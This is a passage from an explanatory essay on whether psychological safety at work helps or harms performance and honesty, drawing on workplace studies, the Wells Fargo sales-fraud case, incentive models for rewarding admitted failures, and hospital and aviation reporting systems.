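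People who like their workplace may describe everything about it favorably, including their own work. Only 13% of the correlations in the meta-analysis used different sources for safety and the other measure. Correlations were 27% higher when both measures came from the same source at the same time than when they came from different sources at different times. This also weakens the engagement figures as evidence against the idea that people who feel safe stop trying, since engagement is largely self-reported.

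For groups, Frazier and colleagues found no significant difference between subjective and objective measures of performance. They estimated the difference to be close to zero, but with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, so it could still be substantial.

None of these averages directly contradicts the New York result. Frazier and colleagues tested whether safer people and teams perform better, but did not compare teams with high and low accountability. A positive average could come from teams that nearly all had decent standards. They also found a correlation of 0.51 in groups between safety and role clarity, which is how well people understand what their job requires. A clear role isn't necessarily a demanding one, but the correlation suggests that safe teams that don't know what is expected of them are fairly uncommon, so researchers may have trouble finding enough teams in the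 comfort zone to study.

### Work that requires learning

An average can also hide large differences between settings. In the meta-analysis, the correlation between a group's psychological safety and its performance varied across samples, and chance accounted for only about 22% of that variation. Some of the rest probably reflects differences in what the groups were doing.

Sanner and Bunderson (2015) tested this with a meta-analysis in *When feeling safe isn’t enough*. They classified work as knowledge-intensive if it involved complexity, creativity and sensemaking (working out what is going on when the facts are unclear). Safety was more strongly linked to learning and performance in that kind of work. According to Psych Safety's summary of the article, also titled *When Feeling Safe Isn't Enough*, the meta-analysis covered 51 studies, and 17 of 20 papers proposing a link between safety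 and team learning proposed it without any conditions.

Sanner and Bunderson conclude that feeling safe may not be enough to make a group learn if its work doesn't require learning. This fits what Edmondson expected in 1999, that asking questions and experimenting would help a product-design team more than an assembly line.

*Psychological safety* (Capezio, Barends and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 89 studies for the CIPD, a British professional body for human resources staff, and found no evidence that the effects of safety differ by sector. This seems to conflict with what Sanner and Bunderson found, but comparing sectors could easily miss a pattern that depends on the task. A hospital, for example, employs both people who diagnose rare diseases and people who process invoices.

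Teachers' separation from one another and the choice of a test-based target are more plausible reasons than the type of task for why safety wasn't useful in the New York schools. Teaching is complex and often creative, and a teacher has to work out why a child doesn't understand something. By Sanner and Bunderson's account, safety should therefore be quite useful in a school.

Capezio and colleagues also cite evidence that when people know how to do a task, specific and difficult goals produce better performance than easy ones. When the work is new or poorly defined, mastery goals, which ask people to learn how to solve the problem, tend to work better than goals that focus attention on how others will judge the result. In an experiment by Ashauer and Macan (2013), leaders who set mastery goals raised their teams' psychological safety by 0.78 standard deviations, a large effect. So a manager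 can demand a lot in a way that makes people feel safer, though a pass-or-fail test target is close to the opposite of a mastery goal.

This field has little good evidence about causes. Capezio and colleagues placed only eight of the 89 studies they reviewed in the upper levels of their quality scale, and most of the others surveyed people at a single point in time. They found no studies that measured the effect of a program designed to raise psychological safety.

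### The case for having both

In a 2025 Harvard Business Review article, Edmondson and Kerrissey respond to the view that safety hurts performance. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they argue that safety doesn't have to get in the way of accountability, because leaders can still address mistakes. They also advise leaders to talk less about psychological safety and more about the goal and why everyone's input matters, which might keep a team out of the complaining zone.

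Their reply is right about what the two terms mean, since a manager can expect an engineer to improve a failed design without making him regret reporting it. But the reply claims only that safety and accountability can exist together, and the summary gives no comparison of teams to support that claim. The claim is also compatible with the result Higgins and colleagues report, that the schools with relatively low safety and high accountability did best.

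*Years together don't make speaking up easier* (Halvorsen, 2026), an interview-based article about Bård Fyhn's research at the Norwegian School of Economics, also calls it a myth that psychological safety means an absence of accountability. It adds that safety works best within clear boundaries. This is an informed opinion, as Fyhn's study examined how teams become safe, not whether accountability changes the effects of safety.

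Francesco Cangiano's *How safe is too safe?*, also from 2026, offers a more precise theory, which separates interpersonal and structural pressure to be careful. Psychological safety reduces interpersonal pressure, such as the prospect of embarrassment in front of colleagues, but structural pressure, such as a formal review or a recorded inspection, can remain however friendly the team is. Cangiano expects very high safety to harm performance mainly where structural pressure is weak. This fits the finding in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* that collective accountability reduced the harm.

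The New York schools fit this idea less well, because they all faced a federal target and safety was still associated with worse results. Cangiano could answer that a target for the whole school puts little pressure on any one teacher. He could also argue that people may not distinguish well between a team that forgives honest errors and one that forgives careless work, so a leader who means to forgive only honest errors may end up with a team that forgives careless work too.

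Cangiano's article offers propositions to test but no new data. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether safety helps more when accountability is high, so the four-year-old schools study remains the main evidence.

### What people do and how someone scores it

The evidence in favor of low safety with high accountability comes from teachers, who mostly work apart and were judged by whether their students reached a cutoff score on a test. The evidence for safety is strongest where people have to solve unfamiliar problems together, and where researchers measure learning or ask someone to rate the work. Safety has made almost no difference, on average, to objective measures of individual output. These results don't settle what a surgical team or a group of software engineers should do, because their work combines routine steps with unexpected problems.

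Measures that cover a short period can also miss the value of speaking up, because some of the most valuable things people say at work prevent very rare events. Sales or test scores record what a group produces in an ordinary year. In 1977, two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. Cangiano notes that this happened partly because junior crew members couldn't effectively challenge a senior captain. An airline that judged its crews by punctuality would not have detected this problem before the crash.

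Airlines train junior officers to challenge captains, but crews also work under rules that prohibit nonessential conversation during critical phases of flight. A first officer must therefore be able to tell the captain that the runway isn't clear, but must save a complaint about the schedule until the plane reaches cruising altitude.

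## Is misconduct more likely when people feel safe or when they are under pressure?

Researchers have found cheating both in teams that felt safe and among people under pressure. People who feel safe speaking up may also feel safe suggesting something dishonest. For example, a first officer who feels able to tell the captain that the runway isn't clear may also feel able to suggest leaving a skipped check out of the log. But a crew that expects punishment for a skipped check has a stronger reason to falsify the log.

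### Teams that felt safe enough to cheat

Pearsall and Ellis (2011), in *Thick as Thieves*, gave 126 teams of management students a chance to cheat when grading their own work. Fradera (2011), in *Psychologically safe teams can incubate bad behaviour*, reports that the teams were study groups of three undergraduates who had already worked together for months, and that each team scored a piece of its coursework against a list of criteria that included an issue the assignment could not have covered. A team that gave itself credit for that issue was claiming work it hadn't done.

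The students also rated their own ethical outlook, which could be utilitarian (judging an act mainly by its results) or formalistic (judging it by whether it follows a rule or principle). A utilitarian person may accept a small lie that gets everyone a better grade. Teams that were more utilitarian were more likely to cheat, while formalistic teams made fewer unethical decisions.

The researchers measured psychological safety with statements like those Edmondson had used at the furniture maker. Utilitarian teams cheated mainly when they felt safe. When they did not feel safe, they cheated only slightly more than the less utilitarian teams.

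Pearsall and Ellis had predicted this, reasoning that someone in the team has to be the first to suggest cheating. A student may think that a false tick does no harm, but she can't be sure that the other two agree. One of them might be shocked or tell the instructor. If she trusts them not to judge her for saying "I think our analysis is wrong," she may also feel safe saying "Let's just tick it."

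However, safety also protects a student who says no. A simple invented model shows how these two effects can compete. Suppose each of three members is willing to cheat with probability p, and says what they think with probability q, which rises with psychological safety. The team cheats if at least one member proposes it and nobody objects. Then

chance of cheating = [1 − (1 − p)q]³ − (1 − q)³

Each member objects with probability (1 − p)q, so the first term is the chance that nobody objects. The second term removes the cases in which nobody says anything.

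| | Members rarely say what they think (q = 0.1) | Members usually say what they think (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Most are willing to cheat (p = 0.8)** | 21% | 55% |
| **Few are willing to cheat (p = 0.2)** | 5% | 2% |

Speaking freely more than doubles the chance of cheating when most team members are willing to cheat, and cuts it by more than half when few are. The top row resembles what Pearsall and Ellis found in utilitarian teams. In the bottom row, the one student who suggests cheating usually hears an objection.

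Some evidence suggests that safety frees people to act on whatever views they already hold. In a survey of 208 physicians at a Swiss hospital, physicians' attitudes toward the flu vaccine predicted their intention to get it more strongly when they felt safe in their team. Safety would then help a hospital vaccinate its physicians if they trust the vaccine, but hinder it if they doubt the vaccine.

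The cheating study is limited because its teams were made up of students and, as Pearsall and Ellis noted, academic cheating involves relatively low stakes. An accountant who suggests hiding a loss risks her career, so feeling comfortable with her teammates may not be enough for her to suggest it.

The cheating study also didn't experimentally change how safe teams felt, so something else may explain the pattern. *Ethical Conflict* (2022) found that groups whose members disagreed about ethics felt less psychologically safe but were more aware of moral issues. Some teams in the cheating study may have been honest because their members argued about right and wrong, and those arguments may also have made them feel less safe. If so, making those teams feel safer wouldn't necessarily make them cheat.

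### Keeping quiet about a colleague

Misconduct can also continue because colleagues notice it and say nothing. Hu and colleagues ran four behavioral studies, which the University of Bath summarized in *New study reveals unintended ethical faultline in team-based reward systems* (2024). People who shared a team reward were more likely to stay silent about a teammate's unethical behavior than people who earned individual rewards. Hajo Adam, one of the researchers, explained that everyone gains from the misconduct when the team shares a reward. For instance, a salesperson who reports a colleague's fake order may lose part of her own bonus.

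These studies show that people can stay silent about misconduct out of self-interest as well as fear. They varied the reward and not psychological safety, so they don't show that safe teams cover for their members. Adam recommends mixing team and individual rewards and making it safe for employees to report bad behavior. That safety would help people who are afraid to report a colleague, but would do less for those who stay silent to keep a bonus.

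*Generating the Moral Agency to Report Peers' Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Sumanth, Hannah and colleagues, 2024) looked at psychological safety directly in three field studies that included professional firefighters. The researchers asked participants how willing they would be to report a colleague for offenses such as stealing office supplies or padding an expense claim. They also measured "moral potency", which combines a sense of responsibility for what is right with the courage and confidence to act on it. People with more moral potency were more willing to report a colleague. Psychological safety strengthened this link in ordinary workplaces but weakened it in the firefighting units.

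The researchers' explanation is that firefighters depend on one another to stay alive, so a padded expense claim seems minor by comparison, and high psychological safety may encourage people to let it go. The study measured what people said they would do, and few people know in advance whether they would report a friend. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that psychological safety always helps people report wrongdoing, especially in close-knit teams that do dangerous work.

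Other researchers have suggested that safe climates encourage smaller offenses. *The Interactive Influence of Techno-Invasion and Psychological Safety Climate on Employees' Cyberslacking* (2024) proposes that employees whose work technology keeps them constantly connected feel a stronger need to justify cyberslacking, the private use of the internet at work, in a safe climate, where it seems acceptable. Cyberslacking is close to the loss of effort that Deng and colleagues studied, but the paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for a survey. *Servant leadership and employee prosocial rule-breaking* argues that people who break rules to help someone weigh the risk of punishment first, so they should break more rules when they feel safe. A pharmacist who skips a form to get a patient's medicine out before closing time may be helping the patient, but she leaves no record of what she dispensed.

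### A goal can be enough

Pressure to perform can lead people to make false reports even when nobody would punish an honest one. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked 154 undergraduates to make words from seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds, with different letters each round. Some students were asked only to do their best. Others had a goal of nine words a round, which about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and earned $2 each time they met it.

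Afterwards the students had at least 25 minutes to check their own words with Scrabble dictionaries. On a separate sheet, they marked whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The experimenters left the room, and the students didn't put their names on anything. Students in the last group paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. None of the students knew that an extra round at the end had given each of them a unique set of letters, so the researchers could match each answer sheet to its workbook without learning whose it was.

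| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Students who overstated at least one round | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Overstated rounds among those with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

Students with a goal overstated their results more often than students without one, even when they earned nothing for reaching it. Paying students for reaching the goal may have increased overstatement further, but the difference between the paid and unpaid goal groups was small enough to be chance. In both groups, students lied mostly about rounds in which they had nearly reached the goal. Students who lied about some rounds and reported others honestly had made an average of 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the others.

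Some of these overstatements were probably honest mistakes. Students who were only doing their best had no reason to lie, yet they overstated 15% of their eight-word rounds, so that figure is a rough guide to how often people miscount. The students with a goal and a cash reward overstated 48% of theirs, far too many for miscounting alone to explain.

Most students didn't cheat, and those who did were oddly restrained. Only one took money, a single dollar, for a round they admitted missing. Schweitzer and his coauthors suggest that a false claim helps people justify taking the money. They also think that a narrow miss hurts more to admit and that a small lie is easier to excuse.

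The experiment is evidence against the view that removing fear is enough to make people honest, because many students misreported even though they faced no humiliation or punishment for missing the goal. The goal also did little to improve their work, since the differences in the number of valid words weren't statistically significant. The one-minute limit may explain this, because goals often work by making people persist longer. Schweitzer and colleagues also point out that the students were anonymous, and that goals may do less harm when other people can see what someone has produced.

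Later research has supported the basic finding. *Immoral goals* (Ordóñez and Welsh) reviewed studies in which goals increased unethical behavior, though it acknowledges that hundreds of studies have found that goals improve performance. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) found that outcome goals, which specify a result, did more ethical harm when they were difficult. Learning goals reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance. A sales manager could therefore ask a new banker to learn five ways to find out what a customer needs, rather than to open eight accounts by Friday.

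### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo set outcome goals and penalized employees who missed them. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020), the bank admitted that "onerous sales goals" and pressure from managers had led thousands of employees to commit fraud or sell people products they didn't need. For an earlier report by the bank's independent directors, the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

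The Community Bank, which ran the branches, wanted each household to hold more products every year, and executives cited the rising average to investors as proof of success. By about 2010, many people inside the bank thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling only products that customers wanted. Managers called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

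The bank passed these goals down to its regions and branches, which it ranked in daily and monthly "Motivator" reports. Some managers phoned their subordinates several times a day to ask about sales. During one annual campaign in Los Angeles, district managers in themed costumes formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between the lines to a whiteboard and report a sales figure.

Many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a goal, and witnesses said this sometimes happened. Employees could also earn bonuses, such as $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for 13. But the law firm reviewed 1,341 records of investigations into employees who later left, and found that employees often blamed sales pressure and rarely mentioned the bonuses. The directors acknowledged that these explanations may have been partly self-serving, since fear is a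 more sympathetic motive than money, but thought they fit the other evidence.

Employees forged signatures and opened accounts without customers' permission. Because the bank often gave credit for a new account only if it contained money, some employees moved customers' money into the unauthorized accounts, a practice known as "simulated funding". The bank also surveyed customers about its service, so some employees entered false phone numbers to keep it from reaching them. In one branch, this led to the deletion of at least 192 customers' numbers.

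Between 2011 and 2016, Wells Fargo referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and fired over 5,300 of them. It later paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases, according to the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

The timing suggests that the goals contributed to the misconduct. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. The share of new accounts that held more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. After 2013, when the goals grew more slowly, allegations fell and this share rose above 95%. But the bank was also watching its employees more closely by then, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the slower growth in goals.

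The directors found that the head of the Community Bank and some of her close colleagues disliked hearing negative information, and that even senior leaders were often afraid to disagree. Still, by 2012 regional executives were regularly telling her that the goals were too high and encouraged misconduct. She was unwilling to change the sales model fundamentally. More candor from the branches would not have been enough, because she had already heard about the problem and kept much of it from the board. The board learned how many people the bank had fired only from the legal settlements of 2016.

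Top executives also misread the evidence they had. When the chief executive learned in 2013 that the bank had fired about 1% of the Community Bank's workforce for sales misconduct, he took it as a sign that nearly everyone was honest. The Wells Fargo directors pointed out that the figure counted only employees who had been caught. Firing 1% every year also adds up to much more than 1% over several years.

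On Edmondson's grid, the bank looks like an extreme anxiety zone. It set a high standard for the number of sales but a much lower one for whether those sales were real, and employees had good reason to think the number mattered more. The case is persuasive about how false reports arise, but it involves one company and gives no comparison with a bank that had similar targets and less fear. It therefore can't show whether friendlier managers with the same impossible goals would have avoided the fraud, though the word experiment suggests that some fraud would still have occurred.

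### Safety brings misconduct to light

Much of the case for psychological safety is that people who feel safe report wrongdoing that others keep quiet about. For *Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety* (2022), Ferrère, Edmondson and colleagues surveyed more than 38,000 employees of the drug company Novartis in over 100 countries. Among employees who had seen unethical behavior in the past year, those who felt less safe were less likely to report it to anyone who could act on it, and more likely to tell only friends or family, or nobody.

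This remained true after the researchers accounted for other things that might encourage reporting, such as whether employees trusted the company and thought it was fair. Of those who did report, 80% went to their line manager, so a hotline alone would have missed many reports. Managers tended to feel safer than their staff, so they may not notice when staff are afraid to come to them.

Employees who had seen more misconduct felt less safe. This may be because safe teams behave better. Ferrère and colleagues favor the explanation that seeing misconduct makes people feel unsafe, because they doubt that feeling unsafe would make people notice more of it. Members of a comfortable team might also fail to recognize a friend's padded expenses as misconduct. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, and people may misremember whether they stayed silent or be unwilling to admit it. Whatever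 the cause, people seem less willing to speak up where there is more misconduct to report.

Counts of reports are a poor measure of misconduct because staff may report a larger share of incidents when they feel safe. For example, suppose an unsafe department has 100 incidents a year and its staff report 20% of them, while a safer department has 60 and its staff report 50%. The safer department's staff will file 30 reports and the unsafe department's staff will file 20. A compliance officer who looks only at reports will investigate the safer department, even though it has fewer incidents.

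A follow-up study gives some reason to think that managers can cause the change. *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that researchers tested actions by managers and found that these increased both safety and speaking up. That is stronger evidence than a survey, but a rise in speaking up doesn't show that people behaved any better.

There is also a little evidence that safety discourages the excuses people make for hiding things. A 2026 survey of 303 employees in Pakistani industries, including textile and shoe factories, looked at moral disengagement, or finding reasons why the usual moral rules don't apply. A worker might tell himself that an unreported injury hurts nobody else. Employees who perceived a safer climate showed less moral disengagement, and those who showed less of it hid fewer injuries. The link was weak, since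 the model explained only about 8% of the variation in moral disengagement. The data were also all self-reported at one time, and workers who hide injuries from an employer may be reluctant to admit it to a researcher.

### Whom people feel safe with

Fear of managers can coexist with trust among colleagues, which helps reconcile these findings. Pearsall and Ellis's students trusted each other, and they were grading themselves. At Wells Fargo, employees feared their managers, but colleagues taught one another how to manipulate customers' information, and staff who moved between branches took improper sales techniques with them. One branch manager admitted that he often created unauthorized debit cards to help his bankers reach their targets. Nobody measured psychological safety in those branches, but at least some employees trusted their colleagues enough to break the rules together.

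A team whose members trust each other but fear their manager may be the most dangerous, because the fear gives them a reason to lie and the trust lets them plan it. A statement such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" doesn't distinguish this team from one that also trusts its manager. The Novartis results suggest why the difference matters, since most people who reported misconduct took it to their line manager. But feeling safe with a manager helps only if the manager is honest. When their branch manager said late in the day that the branch still needed a certain number of accounts, some bankers understood this as a request to cheat.

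In the model of the three-person team, pressure would raise p, the chance that each member is willing to cheat, while safety raises q, the chance that they say what they think. If pressure raises p from 0.2 to 0.8, cheating rises from 5% to 21% in a team whose members rarely speak, and from 2% to 55% in a team whose members speak freely. In this example, safety reduces cheating when pressure is low but increases it when pressure is high. None of the studies described here varied safety and pressure together, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

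The model also leaves out people who cheat alone. A banker can forge a signature without a colleague's agreement, so making her afraid of her colleagues may not prevent it. But fear within the team may stop a colleague who sees the forgery from asking her about it. For this kind of misconduct, safety affects how soon someone finds out more than whether people start. Even on a friendly team, a banker who has already forged 40 signatures is unlikely to confess unless she expects some leniency.

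An outside check can help in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how team members feel about each other. *How safe is too safe?* argues that a very safe climate can make formal rules feel less binding. If so, a team that never sees anyone apply a rule may stop taking it seriously. The students in the word experiment might have counted more carefully if they had known that someone would recount a few workbooks at random. The check also has to use information that the people being checked can't change. Wells Fargo's customer survey could have exposed many of the false accounts, but the bank relied on phone numbers that its branch employees had typed in.

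## How can an organization reward the admission without rewarding the failure?

Leniency might get a banker who has forged signatures to confess, but it could also encourage more forgery. Paying people to admit honest failures raises a similar problem, because they have less reason to try to succeed if admitting failure pays nearly as well. Economists have calculated how large the reward for an admission can safely be, while airlines and hospitals have tried to handle the report separately from the mistake.

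### Paying for bad news

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, modeled a manager who hires a worker to run a project. She can't see whether he works hard. Partway through, he privately learns how likely the project is to succeed and tells her, truthfully or not. She can then act on the news. In the best payment scheme, the worker earns most for a success, least for a failure that comes without warning, and something in between if his warning leads the manager to cancel the project.

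Levitt and Snyder found that whether paying for bad news weakens effort depends on what the manager does with the news. Suppose a worker warns his manager that the company's new engine will probably fail, so she licenses a rival's engine but lets the project finish. She still finds out whether the new engine works, and she can base the worker's pay on that alone. His warning then doesn't change his pay, so he has no reason to lie and as much reason to work hard as before, and she gets the warning without paying him extra for it.

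If she cancels the project instead, nobody learns whether the engine would have worked, so a hard worker with bad luck looks the same as a lazy one. She has to pay both for the warning. Smaller interventions, such as adding staff, also make it harder to infer effort from the result.

Some invented numbers show what this costs. Suppose hard work costs the worker 10. If he is lazy, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so it averages 50%. If he works hard, he gets the better of two such draws, which averages 67%. A success earns the company 600 and a failure loses it 600, before it pays him. An unannounced failure pays him nothing. These are the lowest payments that keep him both hardworking and honest:

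| The manager cancels a project when its chance of success is | Pay for success | Pay for a canceled project | Average pay | Company's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | – | 40 | 160 |
| Below one-third | 81 | 27 | 55 | 182 |
| Below one-half | 120 | 60 | 85 | 165 |

The payment for a canceled project equals what a worker at the cutoff would expect to earn by carrying on. In the middle row, that is one-third of 81, or 27. A worker whose project has a one-in-four chance of succeeding would expect only about 20 from carrying on, so he gives the warning. A worker whose project has an even chance would expect about 40, so he has no reason to invent bad news.

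Projects with less than an even chance lose money on average, so the manager would cancel all of them if she didn't have to motivate effort. But then she would have to pay twice as much for a success as if she never canceled anything. She does better by canceling only the worst projects. Levitt and Snyder proved more generally that a manager who wants hard work does better by canceling some of the projects she expects to lose money than by canceling all or none of them.

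She also has to keep her word. Once she hears that a project has a 40% chance of success, she would save money by canceling it. If her workers expect her to do that, she has to offer the payments in the bottom row, and her profit falls from 182 to 165. With other numbers, she would do better not to ask for warnings. Levitt and Snyder suggest ways for managers to avoid interfering, such as moving a team off site with its own budget or being too busy to step in.

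It would be cheaper to pay nothing for warnings and assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, but this may not work if people doubt that their silence will count against them. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* reports laboratory experiments in which people disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other person to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

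Levitt and Snyder acknowledged that they could compare their model only with anecdotes. One of their examples was the independent auditor, who can report bad news freely because someone else caused it. But an auditor who later realizes he missed a fraud has his own mistake to hide. The model also assumes that the manager sees the true result of every project she doesn't cancel, but managers at Wells Fargo often saw fake accounts that looked genuine.

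### How much can an admission earn?

A simpler example shows what happens when a failure can pass as a success. The numbers are again only an illustration. A worker earns 100 for a success and *d* for a failure he admits. Effort costs him 20 and raises his chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7. After subtracting the cost of effort, he can expect

with effort: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3*d* − 20 = 50 + 0.3*d*

without effort: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6*d* = 40 + 0.6*d*

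Effort is worthwhile only if 0.3(100 − *d*) is at least 20. If *d* is above about 33, failing is too comfortable for effort to be worthwhile.

Now suppose that a concealed failure passes as a success with probability *u*, and that he gets nothing if the manager finds out. Hiding a failure is worth 100*u* on average, so he will be honest only if *d* is at least 100*u*. If one concealed failure in five goes undetected, any payment between 20 and 33 keeps him both honest and hardworking. If half go undetected, he needs at least 50 to be honest, but he will work hard only if the payment is at most 33. No value of *d* can keep him both honest and hardworking when *u* is above 1/3.

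The manager also can't give up on honesty and settle for effort, because when checking is weak, failure pays fairly well and the worker has less reason to work hard. If half of concealed failures get through and she pays nothing for an admission, the worker hides every failure and collects 50 on average for each. Hard work is then worth 70 + 15 − 20 = 65 to him and slacking is worth 40 + 30 = 70, so he slacks and lies.

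She has to either check more or pay more for success. If success pays *S*, effort requires *S* − *d* to be at least 66.7 and honesty requires *d* to be at least *uS*, so

*S* ≥ 66.7 / (1 − *u*)

| Chance that a concealed failure passes (*u*) | Lowest pay for success | Pay for an admitted failure | Average pay of a hard worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0 | 47 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 17 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 67 | 113 |
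| 0.8 | 333 | 267 | 313 |

Better checks that cut *u* from 0.5 to 0.2 would save her 50 per project, so they are worth buying if they cost less than that. Levitt and Snyder likewise describe monitoring as a substitute for paying for bad news. They expect monitoring where it is easy, as with bank tellers, and more payment for warnings where monitoring is difficult, as in research.

But more checking can also make people less careful. *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) considers pay that drops sharply once a worker's observed shirking passes some level. For example, a clerk might lose her bonus if an inspector finds more than five careless files. If he sees only a rough sample, she may stay well below five in case of bad luck, but if he sees every file, she can safely be careless with exactly five.

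The manager could also fine people she catches hiding a failure. With *u* at 0.5 and a fine of 50, concealment is worth 50 − 25 = 25 on average, and a payment between 25 and 33 works again. But the fine would also punish a worker who believed his broken design worked, unless the manager could tell a lie from a mistake.

In this example, a worker's expectation of humiliation for admitting a failure works like a deduction from *d*. Psychological safety removes that deduction, which makes honesty more attractive without costing the company any money. But it also makes failure less unpleasant, so it counts toward the same limit of 33. In practice, people aren't this calculating, as the mostly honest students in the word experiment showed.

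### Rewarding success that comes later

The payment example has only one attempt. When people get several attempts, an organization can be lenient about early failures and still give them a strong reason to succeed. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) analyzed a worker who can slack, use a familiar method or try a new one in each of two periods.

Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time. A new one is equally likely to be good, succeeding 80% of the time, or poor, succeeding 10% of the time, so its first try succeeds 45% of the time. If the first try succeeds, the new method is probably the good kind, and its chance of succeeding again is 72%. If the first try fails, the worker can go back to the familiar method. Over two tries, starting with the new method brings 1.05 successes on average, compared with 1 for using the familiar method both times.

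A bonus for an early success would push the worker toward the familiar method, which has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first try, against 45% for the new one. But the new method is more likely to succeed twice in a row (about 32% against 25%), so a bonus for two successes would push him toward it. In Manso's best contract for encouraging exploration, an early success therefore pays nothing by itself, and someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

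When the new method is a long shot, this contract may even pay for an early failure, which can be better evidence that someone tried the method than two successes would be. But the company also has to reward later success, because slackers fail most often and paying only for failure would encourage slacking.

The company must commit to the whole plan in advance. Manso showed that a series of short contracts can't replace this commitment, and in some cases can't get people to explore at all. The threat of dismissal discourages slacking but also gives people a reason to stick with what they know.

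*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the idea with a computer game in which people ran a lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They chose a location, a price, a color and a recipe. In a letter, the "previous manager" described a decent plan for the business district and said he had never tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so someone who moved there would probably do badly at first.

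One group earned a fixed wage, another earned half of its profits from all 20 rounds, and a third earned half of its profits from the last 10 rounds only. Each group had about 50 people.

| | Fixed wage | Share of all profits | Share of later profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the school in the final round | about 60% | about 40% | about 80% |
| Average profit per round, in game money | 102 | 96 | 111 |
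| Average seconds on the decision screen | 24 | 30 | 31 |

People who earned a share of all profits worked about as hard as the third group, but mostly fine-tuned the old plan. Those on a fixed wage could fail without losing pay, but they put in less effort, and only 55% kept careful notes, compared with 82% of the third group. The fixed-wage group was roughly in the comfort zone. The third group worked hard even in the first ten rounds, when their profits earned them nothing, because what they learned would raise their pay later.

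Ederer and Manso then told other participants on the third group's pay plan that the game would end after ten rounds if their profits fell below a set amount. Among those who lasted to the end, about 45% finished at the school. When the same threat came with a consolation payment for anyone who had to stop early, 65% did. This second comparison is weaker evidence, because the payment's benefit was no longer statistically clear when they looked at everyone's choices at the ten-round mark.

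The experiment is good evidence that tolerance for early failure doesn't have to make people lazy. It is weaker evidence about candor, because the computer recorded every sale and nobody could hide a bad round. The participants also knew exactly when their results would start to count and had ten more rounds to recover. A surgical team gets no second attempt at an operation that has gone wrong, so the hospital needs some other way to respond to the failure.

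### Separating the report from the deed

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason argued that organizations need a just culture, in which people trust that they can report safety problems but also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. He rejected a blanket amnesty because workers themselves wouldn't find it credible if it let a colleague get away with something outrageous. An organization with a just culture treats the report separately from the act, much as some AI developers now score a model's confession separately from its answer.

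David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, brought the idea to American hospitals with a 2001 primer for health care executives. Many hospitals now use his way of sorting behavior into error, risky choice and recklessness. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial because two look nearly identical has made an error, so her manager should support her and store the vials apart. If she has stopped scanning barcodes because the scanner is slow and nothing has ever gone wrong, she has made a risky choice without appreciating the danger. Her manager should coach her, and probably buy a better scanner. A nurse who gives out drugs while drunk is reckless, because she knows the risk and ignores it, and she should face discipline. The response depends on the nurse's choice, not on whether a patient was harmed.

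This can get around the limit in the payment example, where the manager couldn't see effort and so had to pay the same amount for every admitted failure. Suppose *u* is 0.4, which is too high for any single payment to work. If she investigates each admitted failure, she could pay 50 when the worker had been careful and 40 when he hadn't. Hard work would then be worth 70 + 15 − 20 = 65 and slacking 40 + 24 = 64, so he would work hard. Hiding a failure is worth 40, so he would have no reason to hide one in either case.

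The investigation has to be accurate. If it misclassifies one worker in five, hard work is worth 64.4 and slacking 65.2, so those payments no longer make hard work the better choice. She would have to widen the gap between the payments, which would make each wrong verdict more painful.

Investigators usually know the outcome, which makes it harder to judge the actions that led to it. If a patient died, skipping the barcode scanner may look reckless, even though half the ward was doing it. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, argued in *Just Culture* (2007) that who decides what counts as reckless matters more than where the line is drawn. A manager who bought the slow scanner has an interest in blaming the nurse. Before she reports anything, the nurse has to guess whether her manager will call her reckless. If she isn't sure, a promise to punish only recklessness may not reassure her much.

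### The aviation waiver

American aviation has replaced much of that guesswork with written rules. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The next year, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, began a program to collect reports of errors and hazards. People in aviation were wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them. William Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline anyone, to receive the reports. Reynard directed the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

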